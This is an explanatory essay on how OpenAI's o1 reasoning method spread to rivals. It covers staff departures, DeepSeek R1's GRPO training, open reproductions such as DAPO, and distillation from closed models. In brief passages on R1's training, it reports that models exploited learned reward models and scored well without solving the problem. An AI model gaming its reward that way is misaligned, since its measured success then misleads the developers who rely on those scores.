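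Greenblatt's account is second-hand information from a single source, and it is about what people at several companies believed, which is hard to know. If it is right, OpenAI's lead was longer than the five months between o1's release and its rivals' reasoning models. Counting from November 2023, when an early version already existed, the lead could have been as much as 15 months. It is also unclear how much of that lead was due to secrecy, because rivals who doubted the idea would have been slow even if the method had been easier to find out.

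### Why the departures left no visible trace

The simplest explanation is that most of the people who left took little knowledge of the method with them. The o1 credits and the secrecy inside OpenAI both support this. If so, these departures added little to leakage, but a merger that drove out the people who built the model could still add much more. OpenAI came close to such a loss in November 2023, when more than 700 employees threatened to resign and join Microsoft unless Altman returned. If they had left, much of the reasoning team would probably have been among them.

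Sutskever is the exception, because TechCrunch names him among the leaders of the o1 project. He took what he knew to a new company, which could hardly have matched OpenAI's engineering within four months. Other leavers may have reached a well-equipped lab but failed to persuade anyone to commit chips to the idea. If so, departures matter little only until a released model shows that the idea works. The same people then become valuable, and the leak has only been delayed. But it's hard to believe that Anthropic would have dismissed the advice of someone as senior as Schulman.

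Legal duties may have kept people quiet. Kokotajlo gave up equity worth at least 85% of his family's net worth to avoid signing a promise not to criticise OpenAI, but The Decoder reports that the confidentiality agreement from when he was hired still limited what he could say. Staff also had reason to take the rules seriously, because Fortune (2024) reported in May that OpenAI had fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, reportedly for leaking information. If these duties prevented leaks, departures are dangerous and the law was containing the danger. The law would offer less protection if a researcher moved to a country where American courts have little reach, or if the help was subtle, since a new employee can recommend one experiment over another without revealing a secret.

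Rivals might also have had reasoning models that they did not release. DeepMind had kept Gopher private for a year, and Reuters reported in July 2024 that Google, Meta and Microsoft were experimenting with ways to improve reasoning. If one of them had succeeded, the absence of a public rival to o1 would not be evidence of how much departing researchers leak. Greenblatt's source contradicts this explanation. OpenAI's employees seem to have believed, wrongly, that rivals had such models.

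Whichever of these is right, the departing researchers had very little time. Leike had been gone for four months when o1 came out, and Schulman for about one. If someone who knew the method would need six months on average to help a new employer release a model, at the constant success rate assumed in the first section, the chance of seeing no model is e^(−4/6), or 51%, after four months and e^(−1/6), or 85%, after one. Real projects almost never finish in their first few weeks, so the true chances would be higher still. The absence of a rival model is therefore weak evidence that departures were harmless, but much better evidence about the rumours, because they had been circulating for almost ten months.

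Nothing in the reporting suggests that Leike or Schulman passed on confidential information. If their general knowledge sped up Anthropic's work, it probably did so only after September 2024. By then every lab could use o1, so nobody can now tell how much Anthropic learned from the two researchers and how much it learned from the product.

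## OpenAI's o1 after its release: rival reasoning models within five months

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, in ChatGPT and through its API. A rival reasoning model appeared 65 days later, and by the end of February 2025 at least five other developers had one. OpenAI had not published its method. The best documented of these rival models, R1, came from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. A published list of the American institutions where DeepSeek's authors have studied or worked does not include OpenAI.

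### What OpenAI disclosed and what it hid

OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), contains very little about training. OpenAI wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to use its chain of thought productively, in a "highly data-efficient" process. It did not name the algorithm or describe the rewards, the training questions or the size of the model.

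Two charts were probably more useful to rivals. They plot o1's accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a test for strong high-school students, against computing power on a logarithmic scale. Accuracy rose smoothly as OpenAI used more compute for reinforcement learning, and also as it let the finished model think for longer, though each further gain required multiplying the compute. Havrilla and colleagues had found in March that reinforcement learning gave small models only modest gains in maths. OpenAI's charts showed that the gains continued at much larger scale, which answered a question that had held other labs back.

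The scores gave rivals a target. GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, solved 12% of the 2024 AIME problems on average. o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each, 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000. Customers could not use this model in September, but they got o1-preview, which solved about 45%.

OpenAI also published several of o1-preview's chains of thought. In them, the model writes "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively", abandons one approach and starts another. Ordinary users would see only a summary written by the model. OpenAI said it decided to hide the raw chains after weighing user experience, "competitive advantage" and the option of monitoring the model's unaltered reasoning. Hiding them stopped rivals from collecting them in bulk and training a model to imitate them, though the published samples still showed rivals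 what a successful chain looked like.

OpenAI's researchers later discussed o1 in public. Brown told Sequoia Capital that thinking for longer helps with puzzles such as Sudoku, where a solution is hard to find but easy to recognise. An engineer at another lab could have taken this as a hint to train on problems whose answers a program can check. The general idea was also familiar. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* described o1 as a specialised extension of the "think step by step" trick, which had been in print since May 2022.

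### The followers

| Model | Developer | Public appearance | Months after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| k0-math | Moonshot AI | 16 November 2024 | About 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Lite | DeepSeek | November 2024 | About 2 |
| QwQ | Alibaba's Qwen team | November 2024 | About 2½ |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | December 2024 | About 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 4 |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | 20 January 2025 | 4 |
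| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | A little over 5 |

Some of the early models were unfinished. According to KrASIA's *Scaling law remains valid but priorities are shifting says Moonshot AI founder*, k0-math could handle complex problems but sometimes struggled with simple ones or solved them in needlessly complicated ways. R1, which appeared 130 days after o1-preview, is a better test of how long a full copy takes because it roughly matched o1 in maths and programming contests.

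These lags probably understate the work involved. DeepSeek had published GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm it would use for R1, seven months before o1 came out. A team starting from nothing in September almost certainly would not have had a reasoning model ready in November. For DeepSeek, o1 may have been mainly a reason to put more chips and people on an existing project, rather than a source of ideas.

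Anthropic had the best-known recruits from OpenAI, Leike and Schulman, but was the last lab on this list to release a reasoning model. This doesn't show that the two contributed nothing, since companies time their releases for many reasons.

### Whether the hints were enough

Jesse Hoogland, in *o1 a technical primer*, argued that OpenAI had "leaked enough bits to tightly constrain the space of possibilities". The announcement implied that o1 was an ordinary language model with a new kind of training on top, so rivals did not need a new network design. OpenAI said that o1 had learned to correct its mistakes, break down hard steps and change approach, so any proposed method had to be able to produce those habits. Brown had said the model worked them out on its own, which ruled out methods that program them in. That left a limited number of ways to combine a chain of thought, some way of checking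 answers and a learning algorithm.

Hoogland uses "verifier" for anything that estimates whether an answer is correct, and lists four ways to use one in training. Readers can check the list against DeepSeek's later account of R1.

| Use of the verifier | How training would work | Did DeepSeek use it for R1? |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Generate many attempts and train on those that succeed | Yes, in a later stage |
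| Evaluate | Have a second trained model, a process reward model, score each step of the reasoning | No |
| Guide | Search through possible next steps, as game-playing programs do, and train on the results | No |
| Combine | Splice failed and successful attempts into one chain that seems to correct itself | No |

The most important part of R1's training rewarded whole answers and ignored the steps, which none of the four quite describes. Hoogland was following a 2024 talk by Rush and Ritter that laid out the candidate methods, and Rush thought something involving step-by-step rewards was most likely. Search also had supporters. Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* described o1 as "doing an online search for the user".

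These were sensible guesses. OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* had reported that judging each step worked better than judging only the final answer when choosing among attempts, and the o1 announcement mentioned a learned scoring function. But a team that acted on them could have spent months on unnecessary work, such as collecting another large set of human labels for reasoning steps. If o1 worked without such labels, a former OpenAI employee who knew this could have told a new employer in one sentence.

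Some outsiders got closer without help, using o1's strengths and weaknesses to infer one of the main ingredients, which OpenAI never described. A commenter on Hoogland's post guessed that OpenAI had trained o1 largely on problems with checkable answers, because it was far better than earlier models at maths and code but no better at creative writing. The commenter added that Nathan Lambert, of the research institute AI2, had already trained a model this way and seen it write remarks like "wait, let me check my work".

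Hoogland wrote after DeepSeek-R1-Lite and QwQ had appeared and cited them as signs that others might already have caught up, so the two models don't confirm a prediction. Hoogland also set aside the practical choices needed to make reinforcement learning work, but warned that they are the hard part. The hints therefore reduced the problem to a few experiments, all of which a lab with enough chips could run, but didn't tell rivals how to make the method work.

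### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek explained its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which it later revised and expanded. The company started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any given token, so running it takes much less computation than its size suggests.

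Developers usually follow this initial training by showing the model examples of good answers. DeepSeek skipped that step for its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, because it suspected that human examples would limit what the model tried. Instead it gave the model questions in maths, programming, science and logic, and told it to write out its reasoning before its answer.

A program scored the responses by fixed rules. In maths, a correct final answer scored 1 and a wrong one scored 0. Code had to pass a set of tests. The model also received a reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program could not easily check them. It also decided against using a trained reward model for these questions, whether to judge steps or final answers, because in its experience a model that trains against one for long enough finds ways to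 score well without solving the problem.

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, turns these rewards into changes to the model. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and GRPO compares each answer's reward, r_i, with the rest of the group. The result is the answer's advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

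Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer has one of −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. Training then makes the wording of the two right answers more likely and that of the six wrong ones less likely. The rarer outcome always has the larger effect per answer, so if seven of the eight were right, each right answer would have an advantage of only +0.38 and the single wrong one would have −2.65.

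GRPO keeps the training stable in two ways. It limits how much the model can gain from changing a lot in a single update, and it penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps.

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. Like *STaR*, the method therefore needs a base model that sometimes succeeds. DeepSeek had its model write 16 answers to each question, and at the start of training the model solved 15.6% of AIME problems. If it had the same chance on every training question, at least one of the 16 answers would be right 93% of the time (1 − 0.844^16). For a weaker model with a 1% chance, the figure would be 15%. Real questions vary in difficulty, but the same method could plausibly work well at DeepSeek and look like a failure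 at a lab with a weaker base model.

The usual alternative to GRPO is proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. It normally trains a second network, about as large as the model, to predict partway through an answer how much reward the answer will earn. This uses a lot of memory and computing power, and the prediction is especially hard when the model may later revise its answer. DeepSeek compared the two algorithms on maths problems, using a smaller model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when one of PPO's settings was left at its default value, but came close after DeepSeek changed it. A team that tried PPO with the default could easily have concluded that the whole approach was weak. Someone with experience could have corrected the setting quickly, but DeepSeek found a better value by experiment.

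During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0% according to the January 2025 version of the paper, or to 77.9% according to the revised version. Its answers grew longer throughout. Partway through, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped. The word "wait" hardly appeared early on but became common after about 8,000 of the 10,400 steps, as the model increasingly went back over its own work. Brown had described much the same thing at OpenAI, which suggests that DeepSeek had found something close to OpenAI's technique, although outsiders cannot check how close.

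### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was a poor product. It mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought, its reasoning was hard to read, and it was weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and built R1 in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable chains of thought. These came from correct answers by R1-Zero, which human annotators and another DeepSeek model helped to rewrite.
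2. It applied reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. It used the resulting model to generate many answers, kept about 600,000 good ones, added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and fine-tuned the base model on the whole set.
4. It ran a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. Trained reward models judged these qualities, and DeepSeek used the helpfulness rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model began to exploit them.

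The scores in *DeepSeek-R1* show what each stage contributed. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to general requests over a reference model's.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| After stage 1 | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| After stage 2 | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| After stage 3 | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 (after stage 4) | 79.8% | 87.6% |

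R1-Zero, which came from the simplest part of the process, already had nearly all of R1's ability in maths. The later stages made the model pleasant and broadly useful. They involved more separate decisions about data and rewards, so an experienced recruit might have saved time at more points.

DeepSeek compared R1 with the version of o1 that OpenAI released in December 2024. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME and o1 scored 79.2%, a gap of much less than one problem. R1 was slightly ahead on another set of maths problems (97.3% to 96.4%) and slightly behind in programming contests (a rating of 2,029 to o1's 2,061). o1 had a clearer lead on graduate-level science questions (75.7% to 71.5%), a code-editing test (61.7% to 53.3%) and short factual questions (47.0% to 30.1%). DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports because o1 was difficult to access from mainland China.

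### A second lab with nearly the same recipe

Moonshot published *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025) on the same day as R1. According to the Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*, the two papers came out a few hours apart, so neither team can have learned its method from the other's paper.

Moonshot also rewarded correct final answers and compared each answer with the average for the same question. It used no tree search, no process reward model and no second network to predict rewards. The model scored 77.5% on AIME. Moonshot's method differed in penalising long answers and in showing the model long chains of thought before reinforcement learning began. According to *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*, a later round of training shortened the model's answers to AIME problems by about 20%. *deepseek R1 Kimi k1.5* (2025) reports that Moonshot let the model work with up to 128,000 tokens at a time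 and found that performance kept improving as it raised the limit.

At about the same time, therefore, two labs had rejected the more elaborate methods that many outsiders expected. This is good evidence that a capable team could find the simple method within a few months of seeing o1. The two results were not fully independent, because both teams could read *DeepSeekMath* and the o1 announcement, and their researchers may have talked to each other. But informal conversations between Chinese labs would not be a leak by a former OpenAI employee.

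### What the experiments cost

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours, and R1 on the same chips for about 80 hours. *DeepSeek-R1* puts the total cost at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and including the computing used to create training data. This excludes salaries and the preparatory experiments on a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model, whose promising results gave DeepSeek the confidence to scale up.

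DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours for the full training of V3, the base model, about 19 times as many as for the reasoning stages. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) cites estimates that the true compute costs behind V3 were closer to half a billion dollars.

Given these figures, a lab that already has a strong base model can test several theories of how o1 works, so a former employee's tip about which one is right saves it some weeks and a modest amount of money. A lab without a strong base model can hardly use the tip. Cottier's ranking for GPT-3, which puts compute first and insight last, seems to hold here too, except that most of the compute went into a model that DeepSeek wanted anyway.

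### Who built R1

DeepSeek's own credits attribute the main ideas to its staff. Junxiao Song proposed GRPO and introduced rule-based rewards for maths. Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo showed that rewarding only final results leads a model to develop long chains of thought. Zhibin Gou proposed a much looser limit on how far each update can move the model. DeepSeek found this limit mattered a great deal, because a tight one discards the learning signal from many tokens and a very loose one can make training unstable.

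Zegart and Johnston traced the careers of the people who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers, including the R1 paper, in a study published by Stanford's Hoover Institution. They looked up each author in OpenAlex, a research catalogue that records people's institutional affiliations. Of 223 authors, 201 had usable records.

Only 49 of the 201, or 24%, had ever been affiliated with a US institution, as students or employees. Of these, 31 had spent one year there, nine two to four years, and nine five or more. More than half of the 201, 111 people, had only ever been affiliated with Chinese institutions. Zegart and Johnston list 65 American institutions, most of them universities and medical centres. The few companies on the list include Google and Intel but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

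The proportions have changed little since then. In June 2026 the same two researchers published an update through the Hoover Institution that covered seven DeepSeek papers and their 356 authors. It found that 80 had an American affiliation and that 145 of the 271 with known affiliations had never had one outside China.

The publication records could miss someone who worked at OpenAI without publishing, and 22 of the original authors had no usable affiliation data. OpenAlex also seems to mix up records for people who share a name. The American affiliations include Pfizer, Amgen and Boston Children's Hospital, which are unlikely places for so many language-model researchers to have worked. Zegart and Johnston list Peiyi Wang among those who moved to the United States and stayed, with an affiliation at Boston College, although DeepSeek names Wang as one of the two people behind R1-Zero. Such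 errors probably inflate the number of researchers with American experience. Hidden links to OpenAI are possible, but OpenAI and DeepSeek both publish their contributors' names, so a credited member of the o1 team who moved to DeepSeek and appeared on its papers would be fairly easy to spot.

Zegart and Johnston instead argue from their data that American universities train researchers who then strengthen Chinese AI, and that the United States should compete harder to keep them. The general skills those researchers gained might well have helped DeepSeek, but they have little to do with marginal leakage, because a year at an American university does not teach anyone how OpenAI trained o1.

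R1 may also have learned from the outputs of OpenAI's models, though this is disputed. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some of the web pages used to train V3 contained answers from those models, but denies that DeepSeek included them on purpose. If those answers helped, R1 was a less independent achievement than it looks, but the help did not come from anyone changing jobs.

### What a recruit from OpenAI could have added

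If someone who had built o1 had joined DeepSeek on 12 September 2024, they could have brought R1 forward by at most the 130 days that passed before its release. The real gain would have been much smaller, because R1 depended on V3, which DeepSeek did not release until December, and the main reasoning runs took nearly 12 days even with every setting already chosen. The recruit might have saved DeepSeek several weeks of testing algorithms and rewards.

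The effect on quality could have been larger. R1 was no better than o1 at software engineering and worse at editing code. DeepSeek said it had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks because checking the results took too long, and that it might fix this by running the checks alongside training. If OpenAI had already solved that problem, someone who knew the solution could have helped DeepSeek release a better model on the same date.

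The 130-day limit applies only to a recruit who arrived after the release. Someone who knew about o1 and joined DeepSeek in the spring of 2024 could have told colleagues what OpenAI's charts would show, months before OpenAI published them.

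## Open reproductions of DeepSeek-R1: what the published recipe left out

DeepSeek released R1's weights and a paper explaining its method, but not its training data or training code. Other teams soon tried to repeat the work from the paper. Their attempts give a rough measure of how much know-how a good paper leaves out, and therefore how much a former DeepSeek employee could have added. In the best-documented attempt, a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University started well below DeepSeek's score on the AIME maths test and passed it within eight weeks of R1's release.

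### What DeepSeek held back

Nine days after the release, Elie Bakouch, an engineer at Hugging Face, complained in TechCrunch's *Hugging Face researchers are trying to build a more open version* (2025) that there was "no open dataset, experiment details, or intermediate models available". The January paper disclosed that DeepSeek had used GRPO and rule-based rewards. But it left out the training questions and settings, as Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) point out in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, their survey of the reproductions.

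DeepSeek disclosed more in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) describes the reinforcement learning questions (26,000 in maths, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic) and gives many settings. DeepSeek still did not publish the data, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. These details came too late for the first reproductions, but they let us compare DeepSeek's choices with what other teams worked out on their own.

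### A plain implementation scores 30%

In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B, Alibaba's open-weight base model with 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek had already tested R1-Zero's method on the same model, which then scored 47% on AIME 2024. The two teams therefore shared a starting model and a published algorithm.

ByteDance's first run scored only 30% on AIME. The test has 30 problems, so ByteDance's model solved about five fewer than DeepSeek's. Since the base model solved almost none before training, the published recipe alone produced nearly two-thirds of DeepSeek's improvement. Yu and colleagues noted that other teams had similar trouble, and suspected that DeepSeek's paper omitted critical details. They then made four changes to the recipe.

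| Version | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| + ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| + allow larger increases in a token's probability | 38% |
| + penalise overlong answers gradually | 41% |
| + give every token equal weight | 42% |
| + use only questions with both right and wrong answers | 50% |
| DeepSeek's run on the same base model | 47% |

### What each change fixed

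Training cuts answers off at a maximum length, and by default a cut-off answer counts as wrong. Some of these answers contained sound reasoning that needed more room, so penalizing them discouraged the model from reasoning well. Ignoring cut-off answers during updates raised the score by six points. The team later added a gradual penalty, which starts at 16,384 tokens and rises linearly to a full point at 20,480. An answer of 18,432 tokens therefore loses half a point, on a scale where a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. This gives the model a reason to be brief without treating a slightly long answer as a complete failure.

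The model also stopped exploring, and its answers to some questions became nearly identical, a problem called entropy collapse. Yu and colleagues traced it to the limit that GRPO puts on each round of updates. At the usual setting, GRPO stops pushing up a token's probability once it has risen by 20%. This doesn't restrain a token that is already at 90%, but a token at 1% can only reach 1.2% in one round. An unusual reasoning step therefore becomes more likely only slowly, even if it leads to right answers. The team raised the upper limit to 28%. If a token rose by the maximum every time, going from 1% to 50% would take 16 rounds instead of 22. They didn't change the limit on decreases, because loosening it could reduce the probability of some tokens to zero.

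Another fault was that GRPO averages over the tokens within each answer and then over the answers, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. As a result, the model learned too little from good long reasoning, and training barely discouraged the repetition and gibberish in bad long answers. Giving every token equal weight added only one point, but the team found it made training more stable.

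The largest gain came from dropping questions whose 16 answers were all right or all wrong, since these give GRPO no training signal. A model that solves a question 90% of the time gets all 16 answers right in 19% of cases, and one that solves it 99% of the time does so in 85%. As the model improved, more of each batch was wasted and the remaining signal became noisier. Yu and colleagues kept generating answers until they had a full batch of questions with mixed results. This took more answers per step but fewer steps, so total training time hardly changed.

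The size of each gain depends on the order in which the team added the changes, and a gain of one or two points is less than one AIME problem. The overall rise of 20 points is much stronger evidence that the changes together helped.

The team also had to assemble its own questions. Grading programs often make mistakes on answers written as formulas, so the team had a language model rewrite each problem to have a whole-number answer. The answer to one problem was 11 − 2√6, and the answer to the rewritten version is 11 + 2 + 6, or 19. ByteDance published the resulting 17,000 questions along with its training code.

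### How much of the gap was know-how

Missing know-how may not explain all of the 17-point gap between ByteDance's first run and DeepSeek's. DeepSeek trained its 32-billion-parameter model on maths, code and science and let it write up to 32,768 tokens. ByteDance trained only on maths and set a lower length limit. A team presenting a new method also has little reason to tune the plain version it compares against. The rise from 30% to 50% compares ByteDance's runs with one another, so it avoids the differences between the two companies' setups, but not the possible lack of tuning.

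Differences in testing can also move scores by several points. When Hugging Face retested DeepSeek's smaller models, the largest discrepancy on AIME was seven points (63% against DeepSeek's reported 70%). ByteDance's final lead of three points over DeepSeek could therefore easily come from differences in testing, but a gap of 17 points probably doesn't.

DeepSeek's later disclosures support the suspicion that the January paper left out something important. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1's first stage of reinforcement learning used an update limit of 10, instead of the usual 0.2. That limit would let a token's probability rise from 1% to 11% in one round of updates, so it hardly ever applies. DeepSeek considered this setting crucial, and anyone who had worked on R1 could have remembered it.

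Knowing that DeepSeek's limit was 10 might not have been enough. ByteDance gained only two points by loosening its own limit to 0.28, though that is too far from 10 to be a good test of DeepSeek's value. DeepSeek also does not report whether it used 10 for the 32-billion-parameter run.

### Reproductions that repeated less

Other projects that people described as reproductions of R1 did much less. The cheapest was *TinyZero*, led by Jiayi Pan, a PhD student at Berkeley. It did repeat the reinforcement learning, using a model with 3 billion parameters on multiplication and the Countdown game, in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to check its work and search for solutions, at a cost of less than $30. The Independent ran the headline "DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game", a much broader claim than Pan's, who had claimed success only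 in that game. *TinyZero* confirmed that the basic effect was real, but it did not produce a general reasoning model, so it could not show how hard the method is to run at scale.

Hugging Face set out to rebuild all the missing pieces in public. The author of its launch post, *Open-R1*, told readers in a reply that the project was not yet claiming to have reproduced R1. The project page, *Open R1* (2025), lists three steps: train small models on R1's answers, repeat the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, and then run the whole multi-stage process. Hugging Face completed the first step in May 2025. Its 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 350,000 of R1's worked solutions, scored 52.7% on AIME, against 51.3% for DeepSeek's equivalent. The project also released code for GRPO, but by May 2026 it had not announced finishing either of the two reinforcement learning steps.

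OpenThoughts trained only on R1's outputs. According to Zhang and colleagues, it collected 114,000 of R1's solutions in maths, science, code and puzzles, and checked them with tests or another language model. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on them scored 68% on AIME, close to the 72.6% of DeepSeek's own distilled model. A 7-billion-parameter version scored 31.3%, far below the 55.5% of DeepSeek's model of that size, although the two started from different Qwen models.

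| Project | Repeated the reinforcement learning? | Trained on R1's answers? | What it left undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | Yes | No | Subjects other than maths; R1's later stages |
| TinyZero | Yes, on two small tasks | No | A general reasoning model |
| Open-R1 | Released code, but announced no full run | Yes | Two of its three planned steps |
| OpenThoughts | No | Yes | Any reinforcement learning |

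Open-R1's model and the larger OpenThoughts model beat DAPO's 50%, but that does not show that their developers could have trained R1. DeepSeek got 72.6% by training the 32-billion-parameter model on R1's answers, and only 47% by training it with reinforcement learning. A team that wanted a good small model had little reason to use reinforcement learning, which was harder, and this may be partly why Open-R1 never finished that step.

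### How the fixes spread

By May 2025, Zhang and colleagues had listed five reinforcement learning runs on Qwen2.5-32B that passed DeepSeek's 47%. Three came from ByteDance, whose later VAPO system reached 60.4% by combining two of DAPO's changes with other improvements. Teams whose runs failed had less reason to publish, so the list shows that capable teams could match DeepSeek's result, but not how many tried.

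The Chinese company StepFun closed the gap another way. Its Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 48.1% using PPO, the older algorithm, with the same non-default setting that DeepSeek had found necessary in its own PPO tests. More than half of the model's 129,000 training questions came from a dataset that Open-R1 had released. Open-R1's reproduction was unfinished but still gave other teams useful material, as an unfinished reproduction of GPT-3 had.

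ByteDance's fixes also reached other companies quickly. Xiaomi, the phone maker, used the looser upper limit and the filtering of questions in its MiMo model. But the fixes did not always help. Skywork, another developer, tried ignoring cut-off answers and found no benefit in the later stages of training, when its model could write about 32,000 tokens. This may be because Skywork had started from models already trained on R1's answers, which left less for the fix to correct. A trick that a recruit remembers from a previous employer could also fail to help a new one.

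The reproductions also make it more plausible that R1 did not depend on outputs from OpenAI's models. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the *Nature* paper, told *Scientific American* that he couldn't be completely sure of this, but that other labs' results suggest the recipe works well enough without those outputs.

The surveyed teams that tried to reproduce R1's reinforcement learning used models with at most 32 billion parameters, whereas R1 has 671 billion. Few of the projects attempted the later stages that made R1 pleasant to use. A full copy of R1 could therefore require more unpublished know-how than these experiments suggest.

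### How much time an experienced hire could have saved

Most of what the paper left out was fairly easy to write down. Each of ByteDance's four changes fits in a few lines of mathematics, and DeepSeek's limit on updates is a single number. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the algorithms hardly differ in theory. This knowledge was missing because nobody had published it, whereas some skills in physics and engineering are hard to put into writing.

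Knowing how to diagnose a bad run is closer to true tacit knowledge. Yu and colleagues warn that small differences in data or settings can grow into large differences in results, and that well-reasoned changes often fail. They tracked answer length, rewards and entropy, and learned that high rewards on the training questions were a poor guide to accuracy on new ones. They wrote down some of these lessons too, including that a slow rise in entropy is a good sign. Someone who had already trained a reasoning model might have recognised the faults in the first run within days.

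ByteDance published its paper 56 days after R1 came out. A recruit who joined on the day of R1's release and knew every fix could have saved at most eight weeks. The team would still have needed time to prepare questions, do the final run and write the paper. If that took three weeks, which is a guess, the recruit would have saved about five. ByteDance may also have been working on similar methods before January, in which case the fixes took longer to find than estimated here.

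The recruit could not have replaced the rest of the team. *DAPO* credits 37 people, 18 of them for infrastructure and six for the algorithm. A smaller group with the same recruit would have known what to change but might have struggled to run the experiment.

Any such advantage would have mostly disappeared on 17 March, when ByteDance released its code, data and explanations. Hugging Face had access to all of this but still had not announced a finished reinforcement learning run more than a year later. By then it was probably short of computing power, staff time or interest, and a former DeepSeek employee's knowledge of the recipe would not have supplied any of these.

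## Distillation: training on a rival model's answers

OpenThoughts and Open-R1 built good small models by training on answers from R1, whose weights DeepSeek had given away. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their weights private, and their terms restrict customers from using the models' answers to train competing systems. Both companies accuse Chinese labs of training on their models' answers anyway. If the accusations are true, these labs are gaining abilities without having to hire researchers from either company.

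### How a student model learns to reason

"Distillation" has two meanings, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* explains. In the technical sense, a small "student" model learns to match all the probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigns to possible next tokens. If the teacher would continue a sentence with "wait" 60% of the time, "so" 30% and "therefore" 10%, the student learns all three figures. Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that rivals can't do this with a closed model, because its API doesn't expose the necessary information. They see only the text the teacher wrote, so they train on that, and most people now use "distillation" to mean this second method.

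To distil a reasoning model, a developer typically takes four steps:

1. Collect questions, preferably hard ones whose answers a program can check.
2. Put them to the teacher and save its reasoning along with its answers.
3. Throw away the solutions that end in a wrong answer.
4. Fine-tune the student to predict the teacher's text, one token at a time.

The fourth step minimises the student's prediction error,

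loss = −Σ log p(y_t | question, y_1, …, y_(t−1)),

where y_t is the token the teacher wrote at position t and p is the probability the student gave it. A token the student thought had a 1% chance adds 4.6 to the loss, and one it gave 50% adds only 0.7. Training changes the student's weights to reduce the total. If the teacher often writes "wait" after a doubtful step and then checks it, the student becomes more likely to do the same.

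Distillation is much easier than reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's rule-based rewards gave R1-Zero little more than one score for a whole answer, while a teacher's 8,000-token solution gives the student 8,000 corrections. Distillation also works on questions the student can't yet solve, because the teacher's solution shows it a way to solve them. GRPO would teach the student nothing from those questions.

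But the text shows only how the teacher model behaves after training, not which rewards its developers used, how far they let each update move the model, or which training runs failed.

### Surpassing o1-preview without knowing how it worked

A team led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University tried both routes in the ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview. Its first paper looked for the method, using tree search to build long chains of thought that included mistakes and corrections, but the search was slow and expensive. In the second paper, *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) instead trained on answers they collected from o1.

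The team started with olympiad-level maths problems and kept those with numerical answers. It had GPT-4o mini rewrite the existing solutions to be longer and more detailed, then fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-72B on them to train it to write long answers. Next, it fine-tuned the model on tens of thousands of chains of thought from o1. Because OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning, the team needed careful prompting to get usable chains and did not publish the details.

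| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 of 30 | 85.5% |
| Distilled 72B model | 13 of 30 | 87.2% |
| o1-mini | 21 of 30 | 90.0% |

The student's lead over o1-preview on AIME is a single problem, which could easily be luck. The results also leave out the base model's score, so they don't show how much of the ability it already had. Even so, a university team had used ordinary fine-tuning to roughly match a model that OpenAI released that September. The student was still far behind o1-mini, which may have been its teacher, since one caption in the paper calls the student the "distilled O1-mini model".

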